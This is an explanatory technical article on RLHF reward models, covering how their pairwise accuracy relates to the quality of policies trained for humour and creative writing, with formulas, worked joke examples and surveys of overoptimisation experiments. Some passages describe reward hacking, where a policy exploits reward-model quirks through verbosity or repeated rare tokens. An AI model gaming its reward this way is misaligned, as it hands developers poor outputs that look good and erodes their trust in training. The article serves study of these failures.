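# Reward model accuracy and the quality of RLHF-trained models in humour and creative writing

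## How a reward model is trained, tested and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards outputs that people prefer. Human raters compare samples of the model's writing, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from their choices to score new samples. Developers then train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. They usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the item that people preferred.

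Suppose a team wants a language model that writes funnier jokes and has two reward models to choose between. One agrees with human readers on 65% of joke pairs, the other on 75%. The second is the reasonable choice if the team knows nothing else, but it may not train the funnier model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models. How that can happen depends on the details of the process, starting with why the team needs a reward model.

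### Tasks without an answer key

In mathematics and programming, engineers can often do without a reward model. They compare the answer with a reference solution, or run the code against tests, and reward the model when the check passes. Open-ended tasks have no such check. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe them as tasks where success is ambiguous, has several dimensions and can't be reduced to one deterministic criterion, so many different outputs can be valid. They study the generation of small web applications, where an evaluator can at least check that the code runs before judging anything else, which isn't possible with a joke.

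In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy rhyming verses in which the ocean grows in the fish's heart. The other wrote looser lines about a three-second memory and the hope of fresh flakes. Both did what he asked, and checking facts can't determine which poem is better.

Competent readers will disagree about a pair like that, and more careful judging does not always resolve the disagreement. In its creative-writing tests, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) sampled its automated judge seven times to average out the judge's randomness, but it warns that this cannot remove disagreement that comes from real ambiguity, and that the "true" order of two pieces is not always well defined. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check", a proxy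 for what looks good to raters, and asked how anyone would give an objective reward for telling a joke (quoted in Willison, 2024).

### Collecting preferences

The team starts with a general language model and usually trains it first on example outputs, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so that it responds to a request for a joke with a joke. From this stage on, researchers call the model the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. The team samples two jokes from the policy for the same prompt and shows them to a rater, who picks one.

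Raters record that choice on different scales. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in the same textbook, describes a common five-point scale running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point version that rules out ties. Developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training, so the label is the same whether a rater laughed out loud at one joke or found it only slightly less dull than the other. "Chosen" also means only that the rater preferred that item to the other, so a joke can be labelled "chosen" even when both fall flat.

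Some datasets take preferences from existing votes instead of asking raters to compare texts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses LitBench, which pairs Reddit stories written for the same prompt and labels the one with more votes as preferred. This is a cheap way to get tens of thousands of comparisons, but the voters may not have read the two stories side by side.

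The source of the items also matters. Outputs are on-policy if they come from the policy that the team is training, and off-policy if they come from people or other models. Reddit stories are therefore off-policy for any language model. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for outputs from the same family of models, and that such data tends to work better because each model has its own writing style.

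### Fitting the reward model

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a single number $r$ and assumes that the probability of preferring item $i$ to item $j$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If two jokes have scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the model predicts that the first joke wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 69%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same prediction, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

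Engineers usually build a reward model by attaching a small output layer to a language model, so that it produces one number for a prompt and its response. Training then adjusts the whole network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose the first joke and 1.17 if the rater chose the second. Training therefore adjusts the scores more strongly when the model gave the rater's choice a low probability.

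Because the formula has a single quality scale, it treats disagreement as noise around that scale. If 69% of readers love puns and 31% cannot stand them, their pooled choices between a pun and a plain joke produce the same score gap of 0.8 as those of a group in which everyone slightly prefers the pun. The score does not distinguish a divided audience from one with a mild shared preference, which seems like a real loss for humour.

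A generative reward model is a language model that reads both items and writes a verdict, A or B, instead of scoring each one. It may write out some reasoning first. Its accuracy can still be measured, since that requires only a choice.

### What pairwise accuracy measures

Razin and colleagues define accuracy formally. Write $r$ for the reward model, $r_G$ for the true reward that lies behind people's preferences, and $D$ for some distribution of pairs of outputs $y, y'$ to a prompt $x$. Then

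$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim D}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]$$

averaged over prompts. In words, accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. In practice nobody observes $r_G$, and the human label for each pair stands in for it. Guessing gets 50%, so of the team's two reward models one sits 15 points above chance and the other 25.

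Accuracy depends only on which response in each pair scores higher, not on the size of the gap. A reward model that scores two jokes 1.2 and 0.4 gets the same credit as one that scores them 0.801 and 0.800. Razin and colleagues treat the spread of scores over the policy's likely outputs, which they call reward variance, as a separate property with its own effect on training. Accuracy also weighs all mistakes equally, so swapping two middling jokes counts as one wrong pair, and so does giving a string of nonsense the higher score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticises accuracy for this, arguing that some wrong rankings are harmless to training and others help it.

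The accuracy figure also depends on $D$. A test set is easier if it pairs good jokes with terrible ones than if it pairs jokes of similar quality, so 65% and 75% are comparable only if both models were tested on the same pairs. Even a shared test set may not represent what the reward model scores in training. Benchmarks consist largely of off-policy outputs, whereas training applies the reward model only to on-policy outputs for the training prompts. In the experiments of Raychev and colleagues, the test pairs were stories by Reddit users, but during training the judges ranked pairs of new stories from the policy. The accuracy figure therefore measured agreement on the human stories, not on the policy's.

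Finally, a test set can miss rare outputs that matter in training. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a huge score to one odd kind of output, which the starting policy produces once in 100,000 samples. A test set of 1,000 pairs drawn from that policy has about a 2% chance of including even one such output, so the flaw would barely lower the reward model's measured accuracy. But training raises the probability of outputs that score well, so if the policy ever samples the odd output, it can become common.

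### Optimising the policy

With a reward model in place, the team trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the average score of the policy's own outputs. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the model after fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's outputs. It is large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would rarely write. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

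The exact solution to this objective, which real training only approximates, multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the reference model was equally likely to write either of the earlier jokes, which scored 1.2 and 0.4, the ideal trained policy favours the first by about 2.2 to 1 when $\lambda = 1$ and by close to 3,000 to 1 when $\lambda = 0.1$. This ratio grows exponentially with the size of the score gap, which accuracy does not measure.

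Developers have several ways of pushing a policy towards higher reward, and they use the reward model differently.

Best-of-N does not train the policy. The team samples N jokes, scores them all and keeps the top one. The method stays close to the original model, even when N is large. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the KL divergence as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and only about 6 for 1,000.

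PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights. The policy writes a joke, the reward model scores it, and another network estimates the expected score. If the score is higher than the estimate, the update makes the joke's words more probable. If it is lower, the update makes them less probable. PPO gives no further credit for changing a word's probability beyond a set ratio, which keeps each update small.

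GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the additional network and samples a group of outputs for the same prompt. Each output's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly the update favours that output. Four jokes with scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.0 have advantages of roughly 1.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −1.1. If all four had the same score, the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

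DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, with no separate score. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred output, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\sigma$ the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\beta$ plays the part of $\lambda$. Minimising it raises the preferred output's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the reference model. The original version works offline, from a fixed set of pairs. In online DPO the policy keeps producing fresh pairs and a reward model picks the winner of each. Only the verdict reaches the policy, so the size of a score gap has no influence here, while under PPO it feeds straight into the update. The same reward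 model, with the same accuracy, can therefore teach differently depending on the algorithm.

### Overoptimisation and the gold reward

A reward model only approximates readers' judgement, so a policy can gain reward in ways that readers would not endorse, which is called reward hacking. For example, if the jokes that raters chose happened to be longer than the ones they rejected, the reward model may have learned to score length, and the policy will drift towards long jokes whether or not they are funny. Lambert mentions verbose, confident-sounding answers as a typical result. Lambert also mentions a stranger one, in which the policy repeats rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) because some quirk in the reward model's training makes them raise the score.

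When optimisation goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it as the regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true one. They describe it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may get excellent scores even on new prompts, although the quality of its outputs has fallen. The KL penalty is the usual way to limit this, since a policy that stays near its starting point has less room to find outputs that score well but are poor.

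Observing how true quality rises and then declines during training requires measuring it repeatedly, for many reward models. This is very expensive with human raters because, as Gao and colleagues explain, the differences are small, each estimate needs many labels, and fitting a curve needs many estimates. They replaced the raters with a large reward model and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as true quality. The gold model labels pairs of outputs, a smaller proxy reward model trains on those labels, the policy trains against the proxy, and the gold model scores the policy during training. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They used 100,000 labelled comparisons and held back a tenth of them for testing. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then declined.

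Researchers still use this design with larger models. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For fiction, Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on the Reddit votes, and its preferences matched the votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. Experimenters can query a gold model as often as necessary and measure a proxy's accuracy against it almost exactly, which is impossible with a panel of readers.

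A limitation of such an experiment is that "quality" means whatever the gold model scores highly. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model's agreement with votes on human stories does not establish that its preferences are reliable on stories that a policy writes after optimisation. The labels are also an artificial representation of taste. In the setup of Gao and colleagues, the output with the higher gold score always wins the comparison, so the labels contain no disagreement and a perfect proxy could reach 100% accuracy. Aouad and colleagues also ran versions with random noise in the labels, drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula, but noise around one fixed ranking is still simpler than the disagreement in an audience whose members find different jokes funny.

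## What theory says about accuracy and learning

The team in the previous section had two reward models, which matched readers' preferences on 65% and 75% of joke pairs. How much this difference affects the trained policy depends on the kind of mistakes each reward model makes and how widely it spaces its scores. Theorists have mostly studied these two factors separately.

### Errors that behave like random noise

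In the most favourable case, the reward model's errors are pure noise. Its score for an output is the gold reward plus an error, $r = r_G + z$. Across the policy's outputs for a given prompt, gold rewards and errors are normally distributed and independent of each other. A high score then comes partly from the error, so the top-scoring jokes will be less funny than their scores suggest. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) call this the regressional Goodhart effect and derive what it implies for accuracy.

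Everything in this model depends on the correlation $\rho$ between score and gold reward. If $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_z$ are the standard deviations of gold reward and error, then $\rho = \sigma_G/\sqrt{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_z^2}$. Wen and colleagues write accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but the integral also has a closed form:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

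The reason is geometric. For two randomly chosen jokes, the difference in gold rewards and the difference in scores are also normal, with the same correlation $\rho$. After rescaling, they behave like the projections of a random point, equally likely to lie in any direction, onto two axes that meet at an angle $\theta$, with $\cos\theta = \rho$. The reward model gets the pair wrong when the projections have opposite signs, which happens in two wedges of angle $\theta$ out of a full circle of $2\pi$, so the error rate is $\theta/\pi$.

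In best-of-N sampling, the joke with the highest score therefore has an expected gold reward $\rho\,\sigma_G\,m_N$ above the policy's average, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution (about 1.77 for 16 draws).

| Accuracy | Correlation $\rho$ | Best-of-16 gain, in gold standard deviations | Gold gained per point of score gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
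| 75% | 0.71 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.00 |

The last column is $\rho^2$, which Wen and colleagues use as their measure of overoptimisation. With a 65% reward model, about four-fifths of the apparent gain is luck. The remaining fifth is real, and gives a joke 0.8 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 79% of what the policy normally writes. Sampling about 200 jokes with the 65% model gives the same result as sampling 16 with the 75% model.

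Training with a KL penalty follows a similar rule. If the scores are normally distributed, the ideal policy's gold reward rises by $\rho\,\sigma_G\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With the 65% accurate reward model, the policy therefore needs about 2.4 times as much KL divergence from its starting point to achieve the same gain as with the 75% accurate model.

Under these assumptions, any accuracy above 50% produces progress, and more optimisation always produces more progress. Regressional Goodhart causes gold reward to lag behind the score, but never to fall. Overoptimisation in the stricter sense, where gold reward declines, requires some other kind of error.

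The accuracies in the table also measure agreement with the gold order, not with human labels. If a fifth of the labels contradict the gold order at random, a reward model that gets 75% of pairs right will agree with only 65% of the labels. A reward model with a mediocre score on a humour test may therefore be better than its score suggests.

### Errors that break the rule

Some errors are systematic, like those of the reward model in the previous section that had learned to score length. That model may have decent accuracy on jokes of 20 to 60 words, where the longer ones often have a proper set-up. But training can push the policy to write 300 words, where the test set's correlation between length and quality no longer holds. A policy also learns to use systematic errors more easily than random ones, because a habit such as writing at length raises the score on every prompt.

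A fixed reward model can also become less accurate during RLHF as the policy's outputs change. At 75% accuracy, the error and the gold reward have equal standard deviations. If the policy starts producing unfamiliar outputs and the error's standard deviation doubles on them, $\rho$ falls to 0.45 and accuracy to 65%. The same happens if the errors stay the same size but the policy improves until its jokes vary only half as much in quality.

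Rare but very large errors cause a different problem. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose that one in a million of the starting policy's outputs has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs once in a thousand samples raises its average score by at least about 1. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.006, because the other 999 samples are drawn as before. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would need a KL divergence of 0.5. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and no more gold reward than the starting policy. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, gold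 reward rises without limit as the developer weakens the KL penalty, provided that gold reward has no upper bound.

The theorem on heavy tails proves that bad policies exist, but it does not prove that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. When one of these models scored 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model, the scores were roughly normally distributed. A bounded score, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 10, rules out this particular failure. The assumption of independence is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate it.

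A more general worry concerns regret, the gap in gold reward between the best policy available and the one that training produces. Wen and colleagues take their definition partly from Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), whose paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* has the subtitle "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". A short calculation for a single prompt shows how that can be. Let $\hat y$ be the output with the highest score and $y^*$ the one with the highest gold reward. Since $r(\hat y) \ge r(y^*)$,

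$$r_G(y^*) - r_G(\hat y) \;\le\; |r(y^*)-r_G(y^*)| + |r(\hat y)-r_G(\hat y)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{d_{\min}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average error on the test distribution and $d_{\min}$ is the smaller of the probabilities that this distribution gives to the two outputs. A small enough $\varepsilon$ does guarantee low regret. But if one of the outputs has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the average error must be below one in a million to guarantee a regret under 0.1. No test of a joke judge comes near that. For any fixed average error, a rare enough output can carry a mistake large enough to ruin the result.

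This is a worst case, and short training runs offer some protection. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves, in a simplified setting, that errors on initially improbable outputs barely affect training over a fixed period. Those outputs must be rarer for the guarantee to hold if training is longer or the errors are larger.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

The formula $\rho\,\sigma_G\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ gives progress for a given distance from the starting policy. If a developer divides every score by 100, $\rho$ does not change and neither does the formula. Training time does change, because policy-gradient methods such as PPO take their direction and their force from differences in score. Razin and colleagues analyse this through reward variance:

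$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

That is half the average squared gap between the scores of two outputs that the policy writes for the same prompt.

Their Theorem 1 sets a minimum training time. To raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, whether the gold reward or the reward model's own, training needs a time of at least

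$$t \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is that of the starting policy and $C$ depends on the size of the desired increase, the KL penalty, the maximum output length and the network. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient vanishes when likely outputs all have nearly the same score. That alone would not be enough, since the gradient might grow quickly once training got going. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives vanish too, so the policy starts on a plateau and can leave it only slowly.

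*MMR1* (2025), a paper on multimodal reasoning, gives a complementary lower bound on improvement under REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. The expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This improvement is measured by the training reward, so it helps readers only if that reward is also accurate.

In Theorem 2, Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which gold reward takes arbitrarily long to rise, and a nearly always wrong one under which it rises quickly. The first model ranks all outputs correctly but gives the likely ones nearly equal scores. The second gives one good output a far higher score than everything else and orders all the other pairs wrongly, so with 1,000 possible jokes its accuracy is at most 0.2%. The full version of the theorem covers almost any two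 accuracy values, so the same argument applies to models with 65% and 75% accuracy.

By Theorem 3, which reward model is better can also depend on the policy. For example, one reward model might recognise only a brilliant pun and another only a brilliant deadpan line. The first is useless for training a policy that almost never writes the pun, because it gives all of that policy's usual jokes the same score, and the second is useless for a policy that almost never writes the deadpan line. The proof constructs this situation with starting policies of equal average quality. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy cannot capture this dependence.

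All three theorems assume exact gradients and very small learning steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. Theorem 1 applies to ordinary language models. Theorems 2 and 3 need tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number for every possible output, so learning about one joke teaches the policy nothing about similar ones. These two theorems also show only that certain cases exist, not how common they are. Razin and colleagues say that accurate reward models are not inherently poor teachers, and that accuracy usually protects against reward hacking in longer training. Their experiments with ordinary language models, covered in the next section, agree with the theory.

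Low reward variance causes another problem when training includes a KL penalty. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on tasks such as planning and mathematics and sorted the prompts by reward variance. The gradient from the reward grew steadily with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a similar term that encourages varied outputs stayed flat. On low-variance prompts, the update therefore came mostly from terms that do not account for the prompt's content. The agents' reasoning came to look varied but hardly depend on the task. A joke-writing model with the same problem might produce jokes that would fit any topic, though Wang and colleagues did not test humour.

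### An example with three jokes

A small calculation illustrates the conflict between accuracy and speed. A policy can produce only three jokes for a prompt, and two reward models score them.

| | Flat joke | Mild joke | Funny joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gold reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reward A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Reward B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Reward A orders every pair correctly. Reward B ranks the flat joke above the mild one, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong. Its accuracy falls to 33% on pairs of different jokes sampled from this policy, because most of those pairs match the flat joke with the mild one.

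Under plain policy gradient with a tabular policy, the adjustable number behind joke $i$ changes at the rate $\pi_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. The average gold reward, which starts at 0.25, then changes at the rate

$$\sum_i \pi_i^2\,(r_i-\bar r)(r_{G,i}-\bar r_G)$$

This comes to 0.000675 for A and 0.0081 for B. Reward B therefore raises gold reward 12 times as fast at the start, although it would score lower than A on any accuracy test. The pair that B ranks wrongly slows the increase, because it pushes the mild joke down, but the large gap between the funny joke and the rest more than makes up for this.

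In this example, A is the gold reward multiplied by 0.02, so multiplying it by 50 would make it beat B by about four to one. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But a common scale does not remove the problem, because a reward model may separate jokes from gibberish by a wide margin and still give nearly equal scores to all the jokes that a competent policy writes. Multiplying the scores also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimates, and in preliminary experiments Razin and colleagues found that it did not change their results.

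B's advantage also depends on the starting policy. If the funny joke has a probability of only 0.01 and the flat joke 0.69, the average score under B is 0.079. B scores the flat joke 0.1, which is above average, so training makes that joke more likely and gold reward falls at first, even though the reward model and its accuracy on the three pairs are unchanged.

Scoring a mediocre joke too low can even help in the long run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that a likely, mediocre output can attract most of the policy's probability before a rarer, better one becomes likely. In one of its simulations, the best output has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. A policy trained on these true values concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there, and the stall lasted longer when the best output was rarer at the start. When the mediocre output also scored −1, the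 policy moved directly to the best one. This seems relevant to humour, since a policy that can reliably produce a passable pun may be slow to learn better jokes. The opposite mistake, a middling score for a bad but common output, slows training in the same way.

### What dividing by the spread does

In the three-joke example, GRPO's division by each reward's standard deviation over the policy (0.0067 for A and 0.28 for B) reverses the result. Reward A now raises gold reward about 3.5 times as fast as B. The division turns A back into the gold reward, up to a constant, and removes the advantage B had from its larger gaps between scores. On a single prompt, GRPO therefore responds to how well the scores track quality, and much less to their scale.

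*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes a theoretical case for dividing by the standard deviation of rewards within each prompt. It interprets the division as an adaptive step size that takes longer steps on prompts where the objective is flatter. It proves a better convergence bound than for plain policy gradient when the average standard deviation within prompts is below 0.4. The proof assumes exact gradients, rewards of 0 or 1, a single correct answer per question, and prompts that do not interfere with one another. In the paper's mathematics experiments, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically clear difference at 7 billion. Those tasks have answer keys, so the scores contained no mistaken judgements of taste that the division could amplify.

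GRPO's division by the standard deviation can do harm when the reward is learned and groups are small. When groups of eight are sampled from the original three-joke policy, 43% contain no funny joke. In nearly all of those, B separates only the flat jokes from the mild ones, which it orders wrongly, and the division makes that gap of 0.1 count as much as a large one. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, GRPO with reward B lowers gold reward at the start of training. Without the division, B still raises gold reward on average, because groups with a funny joke have much larger gaps and so carry more weight.

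Random noise has a similar effect. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models the score as true quality $f$ plus noise of variance $\tau^2$, so the variance of the scores within a group is roughly $\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2$. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives every prompt the same total influence on the update, however little of the variance in its scores comes from quality. If Reward A's scores carried random errors with a standard deviation of only 0.01, about 69% of their variance would be noise, and the division would amplify that noise along with the signal.

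Suppose a judge gives seven jokes a 6 and the eighth a 7. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, calculates that the eighth output gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35 each, the same as if one answer were right and seven wrong. If the judge's one-point differences are mostly chance, the direction of the update is too. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, rather than that of the eight scores, keeps small differences small.

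The division offers some protection against huge errors. In a group of eight, an output whose score is far too high can get an advantage of at most about 2.6, however large the error. But as *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) points out, the other seven outputs then get almost identical advantages, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of them were better.

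In experiments on open-ended tasks, training has mostly worked better without the division. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with eight outputs per prompt and a learned reward model. Removing the division raised its win rate on creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%, as judged by GPT-4o, though the error ranges overlap slightly. In a variant that also rewarded outputs for differing in meaning, removing the division made no clear difference to creative writing (69.7% with it and 68.8% without) but considerably increased variety. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which get nearly the same advantages after the division. In its comparison, subtracting the average and multiplying by a fixed factor gave faster improvement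 and a higher peak training reward, which is weaker evidence about quality than the win rates.

A reward model that gives jokes very similar scores is therefore less of a problem for a team training a joke writer with GRPO, provided that the small differences in score reflect real differences in quality. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues suggest training only on the prompts with the highest reward variance in each round. They found that prompts with almost no variance still produced sizeable gradients with almost no useful signal.

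### Why best-of-N needs only the ranking

None of this matters for best-of-N, which uses the reward model only to pick the top candidate. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. Such a model ranks all outputs in the same order as the gold reward, so it picks the candidate with the highest gold reward, and no other reward model can do better with the same candidates.

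Reward A, which was slow under plain policy gradient, is therefore ideal for best-of-N. With two samples from the original three-joke policy, it raises the expected gold reward from 0.25 to 0.415. Reward B lowers it to 0.235, because it picks the flat joke whenever the two candidates are flat and mild. The gap closes as N grows. With 50 samples, the candidates include the funny joke 99.5% of the time, and B picks it whenever it is there.

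## Experiments with a simulated standard of quality

The theorems in the previous section show that an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly and an inaccurate one quickly, but not how often this happens with reward models that developers would use. To find out, researchers have to train policies on many reward models of known accuracy and measure the quality of each policy, usually with a gold reward model. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 did this, with results that seem to conflict. Wen and colleagues found that more accurate reward models usually gave better policies. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate ones gave the best policies. In the main experiment of Razin and colleagues, accuracy correlated negatively with how much the policies improved. Much of the conflict comes from which reward models each group chose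 to compare.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues, who introduced this design, found that simple curves describe how gold reward rises and then declines. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward is

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ how soon it turns. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the best achievable gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

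With PPO, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while $\beta$ shrank as the proxies grew. The formula therefore gives all of them the same gold reward at a KL divergence of 1, where $\log d$ is zero, and different rewards only at larger divergences. This means a short training run can make a weak reward model look as good as a strong one, even if it would do much worse in a longer run.

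Gao and colleagues compared gold reward with the proxies' loss on held-out pairs, which also reflects the size of score gaps. They found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss reach the same gold reward under best-of-1,000, whether they achieve that loss with a larger model or more data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed close to chance and barely improved the policy.

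Aouad and colleagues have since found that the peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as the number of comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, though for their smallest proxy $\log M$ fitted almost as well. A second gain of the same size would take about 150 million comparisons on the $\log M$ curve and over a billion on the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve. The pattern held even when random noise made a third of the labels contradict the gold order, which is mildly encouraging for humour. These tests used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled outputs, and did not train a policy.

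### Ten reward models with flipped labels

To relate accuracy to outcomes, Wen and colleagues needed reward models that agreed with one another to different degrees. They trained ten, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on about 112,000 preference pairs from public datasets, and flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which makes 90 combinations.

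A proxy's accuracy was its agreement with the gold model on response pairs from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. Wen and colleagues then optimised a policy against each reward model on the 2,733 distinct RewardBench prompts, once by best-of-1,280 and once by PPO without a KL penalty. They measured success as

$$\frac{J_G(\pi)-J_G(\pi_0)}{J_G(\pi^*)-J_G(\pi_0)}$$

where $J_G$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ a policy optimised against the gold model itself with the same settings. A value of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and a negative value means that the policy got worse.

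The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.66 and 0.47, respectively. If there are no ties, this means that the more accurate of two reward models also led to the better result in about 83% of comparisons for best-of-N and 73% for PPO. That would give the team choosing between a 65% and a 75% model a fairly good reason to pick the 75% one.

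Wen and colleagues call the correlation of 0.75 weak, which seems an understatement, but they are mainly concerned that reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different outcomes. The most accurate proxy often did not give the best policy. They averaged 1 divided by the rank of the most accurate proxy's policy, which would give 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO.

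Reporting the PPO correlation to two decimal places also overstates its precision. In a separate test of KL penalties with the same reward models, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. The 90 combinations are not independent either, because they come from only ten reward models and ten policies per method.

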